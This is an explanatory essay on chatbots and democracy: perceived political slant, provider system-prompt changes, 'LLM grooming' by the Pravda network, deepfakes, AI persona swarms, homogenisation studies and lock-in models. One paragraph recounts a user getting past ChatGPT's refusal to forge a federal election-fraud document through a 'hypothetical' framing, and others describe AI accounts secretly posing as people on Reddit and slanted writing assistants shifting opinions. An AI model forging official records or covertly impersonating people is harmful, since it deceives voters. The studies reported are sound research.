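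It is better to show people the kind of answers they would actually get. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans saw most models as leaning left on many questions. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people saw less slant. The study measures perceived slant, which matters for trust, but readers can perceive slant in a correct answer.

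Cen and colleagues asked models which candidate various adjectives fitted best. The models most often linked Donald Trump with "divisive" and "corrupt", and Kamala Harris with "compassionate" and "honorable". One could call that bias or an accurate summary of what people have written about the two candidates. Which it is depends on what a neutral chatbot should do, and we can't determine that from the data.

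One standard is equal treatment, where a chatbot applies the same rules to both sides. Another is equal results, where both sides come out looking equally good. These standards conflict whenever the sides differ in accuracy. Suppose 20% of one party's claims are false and 40% of the other's are. A chatbot that corrects every false claim will correct the second party twice as often. It treats the parties equally, but the second party's supporters will probably consider it biased. To avoid this, the chatbot would have to leave some false claims uncorrected.

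OpenAI's stated standard is "objective by default, with the user in control". Putting the user in control allows a good deal of political advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who asked Anthropic's Claude for progressive sources and help voting strategically against a Republican candidate for mayor. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another Democrat. People who think a chatbot should follow the user's values will find this useful, but those who think it should never recommend candidates will object. An audit that asks only "Who should I vote for?" without any context would miss such cases.

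Governments have also taken sides in the dispute. *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that the Trump administration has used executive orders and federal purchasing to push companies away from what it calls "woke" AI. An auditor should therefore state which standard of neutrality a test applies. A good way to start is with paired questions, such as asking a chatbot for the best case for a water tax and then for the best case against it. If it writes a full argument for one side and a hedged paragraph for the other, it fails by most definitions of neutrality.

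### Changes made by the provider

On 14 May 2025, Grok began writing about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Its developer, xAI, said someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

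The episode shows that whoever controls a chatbot's instructions can, within hours, change the answers that a very large number of people get. No one has published a measurement of its effect on anyone's beliefs. Users noticed quickly because the claims were so out of place. They would be less likely to notice a slant in answers to questions about South Africa itself, so auditors need to run regular tests with fixed questions.

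A model's published instructions help with such checks but explain only part of its behaviour. When the Brennan Center asked chatbots for 100 prompts that could produce fake evidence of election fraud, most refused. Grok wrote them, with the explanation that election disinformation was not a disallowed activity. Norden told Hendrix that this probably reflected Grok's published system prompt, which listed other forbidden uses but not that one. In a later test, Grok no longer gave this reason but still wrote the prompts.

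### Material planted for chatbots to find

Outsiders can also influence a model's answers by publishing material that the model will learn from in training or find in a web search. The best-known case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Many researchers think its purpose is to reach AI models rather than human readers, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

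In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims about a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions, withholding the full list, and including in its count answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. In the paper's own test, four chatbots supported a false claim in 5% of answers and cited Pravda sites in 8%, usually with a warning or alongside conflicting reports.

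Almost all of these citations answered narrow questions about details that mainstream media had not covered. The researchers therefore blame "data voids", topics on which reliable information is scarce, and find little evidence of grooming. Their results suggest that the network has not changed what chatbots say about well-known subjects. But a network that publishes millions of articles is well placed to fill data voids, and may be doing so deliberately. The finding is therefore better evidence that planted material works on poorly covered topics than that planting fails.

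NPR and NewsGuard ran a larger test in July 2026, using 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. They asked about each story neutrally and with a leading question, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Unlike most audits, this one also tested search engines, which failed more often than the chatbots. But one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have made search look worse. AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and ordinary results, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories.

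Google objected that such questions are rare. That is a fair reason not to use the results to estimate how often people see propaganda, but they can still be used to compare products. The answers also depend on the language of the question. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese, probably because the state controls much of what people publish in that language.

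Training a model for a particular country does not necessarily make the model resistant to disinformation. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared four models that developers had adapted from the same base for different language communities. The Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when the questions were in Russian, while the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. Some developers now remove disinformation before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose training data excluded the Pravda network and sites on the European Union's sanctions list.

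American political groups have also begun to track and shape what chatbots say about candidates. Run for Something, a progressive group, built a tool that shows campaigns what chatbots say about their candidates, according to WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026). American Bridge, a liberal group, openly tries to shape the answers, although its president told NOTUS that nobody had yet written a playbook for this. Much of this resembles the long-standing practice of improving a website's search ranking, and voters may benefit if a candidate publishes clear policy pages that chatbots can find. It becomes deceptive when a campaign conceals its role by publishing through a site that looks like a local newspaper. It is not known whether either method has changed any votes.

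### Deepfakes and the liar's dividend

Almost anyone can now make a convincing fake. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, voters received calls in an imitation of President Biden's voice that discouraged them from voting. The recording cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make, according to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024). A political operative later admitted commissioning it. Nobody has shown how many people stayed at home because of the calls.

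Safeguards have improved since then, but users can often get around them. In the tests Norden described to Hendrix, one version of ChatGPT refused to make a federal document about covered-up election fraud, but offered one from a "Department of Hypothetical Security" instead. A faster version then removed the label marking the document as fake and put in the real department's name. Chatbots were also very poor at recognising AI-made images, including those their own tools had produced, and sometimes credited them to an invented photographer. Someone who asks a chatbot to check a suspicious picture may therefore become more convinced that it is real.

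The existence of convincing fakes also helps politicians deny things that are true. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Harris rally was made with AI. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether such denials work. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of real political scandals, followed in some cases by an invented response from the politician. Politicians who falsely called a story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent.

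This worked against written reports but mostly failed against video. The false claims also did not reduce general trust in the media, which is evidence against the fear that every such denial makes people doubt everything. But Schiff and colleagues ran these experiments before convincing AI video was widely available. The experiments are worth repeating, because false denials of video may work better now that viewers know how easy it is to fake.

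### AI personas that imitate a public

A crowd of fake people might be more persuasive than a single fake video, because people often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of groups of AI agents that keep stable identities and memories, coordinate towards a shared goal, vary what they write and adapt to people's reactions, all with little human supervision. Older networks of automated accounts could be spotted because they posted the same text, which such a swarm would avoid.

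The individual abilities already exist. Westwood's survey agent kept up an invented identity through a whole questionnaire. In 2025 it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly run AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than a thousand comments over several months, some under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor, and users apparently did not realise they were AI. After the forum's moderators protested, the researchers did not publish their results.

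Documented operations have so far been less impressive. OpenAI has reported on covert influence operations since February 2024, and in its May 2024 report, none of the five operations using its models scored above 2 on a six-point scale of impact. But companies can report only what they detect, and a successful swarm would be harder to detect than a clumsy one. The article in *Science* warns about swarms and proposes countermeasures, but it does not measure how much a swarm would change what people believe about public opinion. Researchers could test this by randomly varying how many fake supporters appear in a simulated discussion and then asking participants what share of the public agrees with them.

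### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Before the 2024 elections, the main fear was that a flood of deepfakes would deceive voters. Atlantic Council (2024) observed in October that few had had the impact people feared, and that most served as memes rather than credible evidence. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan found that half of the cases involved no intent to deceive, and judged that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. These findings are good evidence that the feared flood did not happen, but weaker evidence against small effects.

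By 2026, AI had become a routine campaign tool, especially for Republicans. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that Republican strategists were using it to simulate voters' attitudes and track opinion on social media. One operative expected AI agents to start phoning voters. Few Democrats had used AI in advertisements. Schneier on Security noted that the White House had also made AI-generated memes part of its online messaging. These memes are mostly open propaganda, so they would raise a count of AI-made political content even if deception did not increase.

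The larger change since 2024 is that many more voters now ask chatbots about elections. The audits show that chatbots became more accurate over that period and consistently rejected familiar conspiracy theories, but still gave incomplete answers about local rules and candidates. The audits don't show whether these answers led anyone to miss a deadline or choose a different candidate. To estimate that, researchers would need to know what voters asked, what answers they received, and what they would otherwise have read. Cen and colleagues recorded answers throughout the 2024 campaign because researchers can't go back later to test what a chatbot would have said on a particular day.

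## Testing whether ideas, opinions and language become more alike

An audit checks one answer at a time, so it can't show what happens when a whole population gets the same answer. People who rely on the same source share its errors, and a simple calculation shows how much accuracy a group can lose as a result.

### How a more accurate adviser can hurt a group

Suppose 101 residents vote on whether a new filter will bring the lead in the town's water below the legal limit. Each judges independently and has a 60% chance of being right. On average 60.6 of them will vote correctly, with a standard deviation of about 4.9 from one vote to the next. A correct majority needs 51 votes, which is about two standard deviations below that average, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. The exact formula adds up the chance of every correct majority:

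P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k), for k from 51 to 101

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k residents are right.

Now suppose everyone asks the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time, and votes as it suggests. Each resident's chance of being right rises from 60% to 80%, but the town's chance falls from 98% to 80%, because everyone votes the wrong way whenever the chatbot is wrong.

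The table shows what happens if only some residents follow the chatbot and the rest still judge for themselves.

| Residents who follow the chatbot | Average resident is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 10 | 62% | 96% |
| 20 | 64% | 87% |
| 30 | 66% | 81% |
| 101 | 80% | 80% |

Most of the damage occurs by the time 30 residents follow the chatbot. When the chatbot is wrong, the residents who ignored it can usually outvote its followers only if fewer than about one in six residents follow it.

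The result depends on the strong assumptions that the question has a right answer and that residents are right more often than not. If each resident had only a 40% chance of being right, the majority would almost always be wrong and the chatbot would help a great deal. The chatbot would also help if it were right more than 98% of the time. The result assumes independent judgments too, but real residents are never fully independent, since many read the same newspaper. The majority's accuracy without the chatbot is therefore probably well below 98%, so the chatbot would reduce it by less.

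Using different chatbots would help too, but how much depends on how similar their errors are. If the residents split evenly between three chatbots, each right 80% of the time, and the chatbots' errors were independent, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. If all three chatbots got the same questions wrong, the majority would be right only 80% of the time.

### Three claims and how to measure them

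People who worry that AI makes everyone the same often treat three claims as one: that models resemble one another, that people who use a model write alike, and that people come to think alike. Each can be true without the others. For example, a thousand people could use the same chatbot to polish their letters to the council and still disagree about the water tax as much as before.

The simplest measure of similarity is word overlap. "The council should raise the water tax" and "The council should not raise the water tax" share six of their seven distinct words, an overlap of 86%, although they have opposite meanings. Word overlap can also miss similarity, because a model can use a broad vocabulary and still convey essentially the same meaning every time (Rios-Sialer, 2026, *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*).

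Researchers use embeddings to approximate how similar texts are in meaning. A trained model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers then treat the lists as arrows and compute the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a||b|). The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. Embeddings also reflect topic, length and tone, so two texts can score high without containing the same idea.

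Neither measure shows what people believe. To learn that, researchers have to ask people and measure how widely their answers vary, using the standard deviation or the chance D that two people picked at random disagree. A change in the average doesn't show that opinions have become more alike, because if everyone moves five points in the same direction, the average changes but people disagree as much as before.

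### Whether models resemble one another

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from records of real chatbot use and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They describe 25 of the models in detail. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When the researchers plotted the 25 models' metaphors about time, they saw two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

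These scores are far above the 0.1 to 0.2 that the researchers got for randomly paired answers, partly because those pairs mostly answered different requests. Two advertisements for a phone case will resemble each other more than either resembles an essay about oxygen. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

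Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model record what each metaphor compared time to. Of the answers from 43 of the original models, 90% compared time to a river and only 3% to weaving. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, although the answers were still very similar. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

More importantly, neither study has a human comparison. People have likened time to a river since ancient Greece, so many human writers might use the same metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to test this in a small pilot with online workers, but suspected that AI had written most of the answers.

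A test published in October 2026 avoids both problems. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and asked for one-word answers so that exact matches could be counted without embeddings. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "hammer" 95% of those for tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single word made up at least 80% of the answers. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

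For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with American students who had listed examples of each category in an earlier study. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. For trees, only 31% of the students named an oak first. In the 14 categories with full data, giving each model one vote, the models' answers were as varied as a set of 2.2 equally common answers, compared with 8.9 for the students. The comparison is not exact, because the students wrote lists and the data are about 20 years old, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. A broader group of people would probably have varied even more than the students did.

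The models' less common answers were alike too. Among models that didn't answer "ketchup" when asked for a condiment, 91% of answers were "mustard". When Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models for an unusual fruit, durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers. Someone who consults a second chatbot for a different idea, or asks the first one to be original, may get less variety than they expect.

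Some models give more conventional answers than others. Parikh scored each model, in bits, by how unlikely its answers were given the other models' answers. Each extra bit means the answers were half as likely on average. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conventional at 1.0 bits, and Microsoft's Phi-4 was the least at 5.3. Newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models tended to be more conventional than older ones, but some of the latest Claude models were less conventional than earlier ones. When allowed to reason before answering, 22 of 25 models gave more common answers.

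Naming a tree has no wrong answers, so these results don't show that models make the same mistakes, which is what would matter for the town's vote. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) provides more relevant evidence because it compares the judgements that models and people make about the same material. The models agreed with one another several times more than with human readers, and no model agreed with readers more than another reader did. This is another reason not to replace survey respondents with AI, since even a simulated public built from several different models may give nearly uniform opinions.

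### Where the sameness comes from

Post-training turns a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, into an assistant. The first step, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on examples of requests and good answers. Many researchers blamed models' repetitive output on the later steps, which reward the model for preferred or correct answers.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, measured how similar answers were after each training step in two families of openly documented models. Answers were already very alike after supervised fine-tuning, and later steps added only a little similarity. To test whether fine-tuning caused this, they trained a small base model on about 950 general examples, plus 30 metaphors on subjects outside the planned test. The model still came to use some metaphors repeatedly, such as comparing time to a river.

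The researchers then added one metaphor for each test topic. When it was the metaphor the model already used most, its share rose to between 48% and 92% of answers. When it was an odd one, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not adopt it. The base models also converged without any extra training. When the prompt opened with "Sure! Happy to help", one base model compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, and two others compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%.

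Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it. Parikh's results largely support this. Base models already ranked the most popular answer first among the leading candidates in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, and fine-tuning produced the largest shift towards giving that answer. But the conclusion is slightly too strong, because both studies found exceptions. In Fortier and colleagues' experiment, the model learned an odd metaphor for time after five to seven repetitions. In Parikh's, one large base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts at picking a word, but after fine-tuning it was the model's top answer, at 14%.

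If base models already have these preferences, developers can't remove them just by adding more varied examples to the fine-tuning data. Changing the request has more effect. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, among answers with an identifiable idea, the share using the most common one fell from 48% to about 35% when they asked a model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, though the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

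### Whether people who use AI write alike

People can reject what a model suggests, so similar models may not lead to similar writing. In an early test, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) asked people to write short stories and gave some of them story ideas from a language model. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But these stories were also more like one another than those people wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer has a good reason to use the ideas but readers as a whole end up with less variety.

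Writers in that experiment were given ideas, but in everyday work people often have their own idea and use AI to carry it out. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied such a case using 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, between 2019 and mid-2026. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem, so their programs are easy to compare.

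The clearest sign of AI's influence is the growing use of 42 as a random seed in computer programs. Programs that use random numbers often start from a seed, an arbitrary number that lets other people reproduce the result. Programmers already liked 42 because of a joke in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, but the share of seeded programs using it rose about four times as fast after ChatGPT's release as before. By May 2026, it had reached 92%.

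Burtch then measured the similarity of whole programs, using a form of word overlap to compare their exact code and an embedding designed for code to compare their approaches. The exact code became more alike. The average distance between programs had been about 0.78, and it fell by 0.0017 a month relative to the earlier trend, or roughly 0.07 over three and a half years. The same happened among people who had competed before ChatGPT existed, so an influx of beginners doesn't explain it. Burtch found no significant convergence in approach.

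The evidence on approach is somewhat weaker than that summary suggests. The data on average distance between programs don't rule out that approaches converged as fast as wording did, and approaches were slightly more alike in contests where more of the code comments looked AI-written. A second measure, which estimates how many independent ways the programs in a contest vary, supports Burtch better. For approach, it rules out a fall like the one for wording.

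Burtch's explanation is that people keep the decisions they care about and delegate the rest. For example, a contestant tells the AI which algorithm to use but doesn't specify the random seed or variable names. The data fit this explanation, since names and routine steps such as loading data converged most while the choice of algorithm did not. It would also explain why the short stories became more alike, because those writers got the central idea from the AI.

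Contestants have an unusually strong reason to be different, because a prize goes to whoever beats the others. Someone writing a routine report has no such reason and may let a chatbot choose the argument as well as the wording. In contests where the programs were more alike, their performance also fell more when the organisers tested them on hidden data. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if similar programs shared weaknesses, much as the residents who follow one chatbot share its errors.

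Whether writing keeps converging depends on how strongly people adapt to the model. In the simplest case that Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, analyse, a writer eventually settles on a mixture of a preferred style r and the model's style q:

final style = (1 − λ) × r + λ × q

Here λ is the pressure to conform, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose one writer prefers "but" to "however" 70% of the time, another prefers it 30% of the time, and the model uses each equally often. If λ is 0.5, the writers end up at 60% and 40%, so half the difference between them remains. It disappears only if λ is 1. Personalised models can preserve more of it. The result shows that using a shared model need not make everyone write identically, but Thejaswi and colleagues tested their equations only in simulations, and nobody has measured λ in real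 writers.

### Whether people come to think alike

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) examined whether people's opinions change when their writing does. This is the experiment on biased writing suggestions that Bengio and colleagues cite. Participants wrote about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without help, and the others saw suggested text whenever they paused, from a model the researchers had instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

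Participants who used a slanted assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side. Few let it do all the writing. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and only 11.5% of their sentences came entirely from the assistant. Even people who spent four to six minutes on their posts, which was plenty of time to write their own, were affected.

The researchers later asked all participants directly whether social media was good for society. In the control group 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had praised it. The two assistants shifted opinions by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, slightly more than the slanted conversation about social media that Velez and colleagues tested. The effect Velez and colleagues found faded within weeks, and Jakesch and colleagues measured theirs only once. Participants noticed the slant more often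 when the assistant disagreed with them (30%) than when it agreed (10%).

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* reports two further experiments, with 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes on several issues also moved towards the AI's position, and most participants were unaware of it. According to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, worries about what would happen if many people used the same biased model.

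The experiments show that an assistant can shift opinions, but they don't show that opinions become more alike. In the 2023 study, the two assistants pulled their users in opposite directions, leaving the groups further apart than they would otherwise have been. Opinions would converge only if most people used assistants with the same slant. Researchers had instructed the assistants in that study to take sides, and 86% of their complete suggestions did so. Ordinary assistants usually have a much weaker slant, if any.

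### Belief offloading

People might also come to agree because they let a chatbot do their thinking. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) calls this "belief offloading" and distinguishes it from delegation, in which someone asks a chatbot to collect arguments about a policy and then makes up their own mind. In belief offloading, a person accepts a view mainly because the chatbot gave it, or keeps it only because the chatbot continues to confirm it.

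They set three conditions: the chatbot's answer must help cause the belief, the person must then reason or act on it, and the belief must last and keep guiding what the person does. In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to shop, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. The newcomer keeps going there and comes to be seen as "posh", although the newcomer's own values favoured the cheaper Aldi. They suggest that one such belief can then change others connected to it.

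The paper is theoretical and contains no new data, but other studies have observed parts of the process. The experiments on persuasion and writing assistants show that chatbots can change people's views, often without their noticing. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, people also acted after talking to a chatbot. Some changes of opinion last for at least a month. But no study has followed the same belief through all three stages. The spread from one belief to others is conjecture, as is the idea that offloading could shift a whole population in one direction.

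It is also unclear how belief offloading differs from ordinary trust. Most people believe their doctor about cholesterol without reading the research, and they are usually right to. Guingrich and colleagues argue that a chatbot generates and frames a view, whereas a human adviser passes on a view that someone already holds. But a good doctor also combines evidence into advice that is new to the patient. It probably matters more for society that people rely on many different doctors between them, but on only a few chatbots.

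Researchers could test for belief offloading by having people consult a chatbot about an unfamiliar issue, then having it give some of them the opposite answer a month later without new reasons. People who had only delegated the research should mostly keep their view, while people who had offloaded the belief should switch. If switching were common, a company could change many people's opinions with a single update to its chatbot. If people instead kept their old view even when given good evidence against it, that would be closer to lock-in, which researchers have so far studied mainly with mathematical models and chat logs.

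So far, only the claim that models resemble one another is well supported, mainly by the tests of short answers. People who use AI do write more alike in some settings, but whether their ideas converge seems to depend on whether they let the AI come up with them. There is no good evidence yet that populations are coming to think alike. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same open questions repeatedly in face-to-face surveys over several years. If AI is the cause, answers should converge more among frequent chatbot users than among other people, and more on questions where the popular chatbots agree than where they differ.

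## Using models of feedback between people and AI

Lock-in could take decades to develop, so researchers study it mainly with mathematical models. Like the earlier calculation about 101 voters, these models can show that an outcome is possible and under what conditions, but not that it is happening, because the conditions may not hold in real life.

More ambitious models add feedback, in which AI and people learn from each other, so each new version of the AI learns from people whom the previous version influenced.

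### How a belief could become locked in

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modelled a group that locks itself into a belief by counting the same evidence twice. To apply their model to the town, suppose 100 residents and a chatbot are trying to estimate how much lead is in the water, and the true amount never changes. Every week, each resident takes a measurement that is noisy but right on average. A resident's private estimate is the average of their own measurements, and their aggregate belief combines that estimate with what the chatbot tells them. The chatbot receives the residents' aggregate beliefs, combines them and announces the result to everyone.

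The correct way to combine two estimates based on separate evidence is to weight each by its precision (one divided by its variance) and add the precisions together. The residents apply this rule to the chatbot, but its evidence isn't separate, because it includes what they told it earlier. They therefore count their own measurements again without realising it. The chatbot then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it back to them. In each round, the precisions change as follows:

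chatbot's new precision = its own evidence + (N − 1) × λ1 × a resident's precision

resident's new precision = their own evidence + λ2 × the chatbot's precision

N is the number of learners including the chatbot, so there are N − 1 residents. λ1 is the chatbot's trust in each resident, and λ2 is each resident's trust in the chatbot. A trust of 1 means counting the other's precision in full, and 0.1 means counting a tenth of it.

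The chatbot's precision reaches each resident multiplied by λ2, and then returns from all N − 1 residents multiplied by λ1. Every two rounds, old evidence therefore comes back multiplied by (N − 1) × λ1 × λ2. Lock-in occurs when this number is greater than 1:

(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 > 1

Above the threshold, recycled evidence grows exponentially while real measurements accumulate at a steady rate. New measurements soon have almost no weight, and the belief stops moving. Below the threshold, the recycled evidence fades and the belief comes to depend mainly on real measurements.

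In the town, N is 101, so trust of 0.1 in each direction gives a product of 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, and anything higher causes lock-in. With trust of 0.2 in each direction, the product is 4, and after ten rounds the residents would be counting their earliest evidence about a thousand times.

Qiu and colleagues proved that each person's aggregate belief converges to the true value with probability zero above the threshold and probability one at or below it. Their theorem as printed refers to the private estimates, but the proof is about the aggregate beliefs. The private estimates converge to the truth in either case, because they never include the chatbot's view.

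In this theorem, a belief counts as false if it differs from the true value at all. The chatbot weights the 100 residents equally, so their early errors largely cancel out before the belief freezes. If the chatbot takes no measurements of its own, the frozen belief will typically be off by no more than a tenth of the error in one resident's measurement. The greater danger is that the residents have stopped learning. If someone replaced the old lead pipes, the residents' new measurements would hardly change their beliefs.

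The result also depends on trust staying the same as the group grows. If it does, trust of just over 0.001 in each direction is enough for lock-in with a million users, so lock-in looks almost inevitable for a popular chatbot. But people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group gets larger, as Qiu and colleagues concede in a footnote. If the chatbot gives all its users together the weight of a single person, λ1 is 1/(N − 1) and the product equals λ2 for any number of users. Lock-in then occurs only if people trust the chatbot more than themselves. Nobody has measured how either kind of trust changes with the number of users, so we can't tell from the model which case is closer to reality.

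### Simulated people and real chat logs

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process using a small OpenAI language model, GPT-4.1 nano. The model played 100 people, with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an "authority" that was given the group's opinions and advised each person. On all four topics tested, the group converged near one end of the opinion scale after many rounds of advice.

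The simulation shows that the process can work with beliefs expressed in ordinary language, but its instructions favoured this outcome. The simulated people were told that the authority had expertise. They also had to take an unambiguous stance and couldn't give answers such as "it's a complex issue", which may explain why the group ended up at an extreme. The simulation introduced no new evidence, so it couldn't test whether the group would resist any. One model played all 100 people, so they were probably far more alike than real people would be.

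The researchers analysed real users' conversations in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through one website over a year. They used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation and arranged these in a tree, from general subjects to specific ones. Their diversity score is higher when two randomly chosen concepts are usually farther apart in the tree. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

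On that measure, diversity fell over the year among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qiu and colleagues suggest that diversity may rise as people find more uses for a chatbot. They also examined three dates on which the website switched to a newer version of a model. The trend in diversity turned downwards each time, although other measures gave mixed results for one switch. Among the heaviest users, all six measures pointed to a decline after new versions, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

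The researchers call this early-stage evidence, and it may be weaker than that. The scores measure what people asked about, not what they thought. Two people who ask about abortion may hold opposite views, and a person can ask about fewer subjects without changing their mind on any of them. The explanation also holds only if each new version learned from users' recent beliefs, and the logs don't show what OpenAI trained its models on.

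### How shared knowledge could collapse

A population can also lose knowledge without coming to believe anything false. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how good personal advice could cause this.

In this model, a good decision requires general knowledge and knowledge of one's own case. A resident choosing a water filter has to know how lead gets into water and what removes it, and also what kind of pipes her house has. In the simplest version, the decision succeeds only if she gets both right. Her effort to work out what her house needs produces private learning, which helps her. It also produces public learning, which helps everyone, because she learns something about lead in general and some of this reaches her neighbours.

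When deciding how much effort to make, she ignores what she would add to the town's knowledge, because one person's contribution is tiny. She makes more effort when the town already knows a lot about lead, since details about her pipes are useful only to someone who understands it. If an AI system tells her which filter suits her house, she has less reason to investigate, and the town loses what she would have passed on.

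General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes, so a community has to keep replacing it. Acemoglu and colleagues measure it by its precision, X, which changes from one period to the next as follows:

1 / X(next) = 1 / (X + C) + Σ²

C is what the community's effort adds, and Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. If X is 4 and Σ² is 0.1, the community has to add about 2.67 each period to keep X at 4. If AI advice reduces its contribution to 2, X falls to 3.75, which makes effort less worthwhile in the next period.

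Whether this decline stops depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how strongly effort responds to its reward. The critical value in this model is 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third.

The threshold of 4 comes from the model's behavior when little knowledge (X) is left. If X then halves, the contribution needed to maintain it falls to about a quarter. The reward for effort is roughly proportional to the square root of X, so it falls by about 30%. With an elasticity of 2, effort falls by half, which is still more than enough, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, so knowledge keeps shrinking. At an elasticity of 4, effort falls to a quarter, the same as the contribution needed.

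When the elasticity is below 4, a community always settles at some positive level of knowledge, which falls without a sudden collapse as AI gets more accurate. When the elasticity is above 4, there can be two stable levels, or steady states, one high and one at zero, with a tipping point between them. Two towns with the same people and the same AI can then end up with very different levels of knowledge because one started with more.

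As AI advice becomes more accurate, the high level of shared knowledge falls and the tipping point rises. At a certain accuracy they meet, and the high level disappears. Above that accuracy, shared knowledge shrinks towards zero, however much the community started with. The old books would still exist, but nobody would know how the world now works. Personal advice would then be useless too, because in the model people can't benefit from it without general knowledge.

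### Why better AI could leave people worse off

In the model, more accurate advice helps people straight away, and each person is right to use it, but it also reduces the knowledge that later generations inherit. Further gains in accuracy help less once advice is good, while each further loss of general knowledge does more damage as less remains. In the long run, welfare (the value of people's decisions minus the effort they spend) therefore rises with accuracy up to a point and then falls. For some parameter values, the best level of accuracy is zero.

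Acemoglu and colleagues therefore propose limiting the precision of AI advice by adding noise to it. They calculate that the best policy would begin with a temporary ban on personalised AI advice, to let shared knowledge recover to above the tipping point. A permanent cap would then keep the advice's precision at the optimal level. A community that already has enough knowledge could skip the ban. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents the same proposal.

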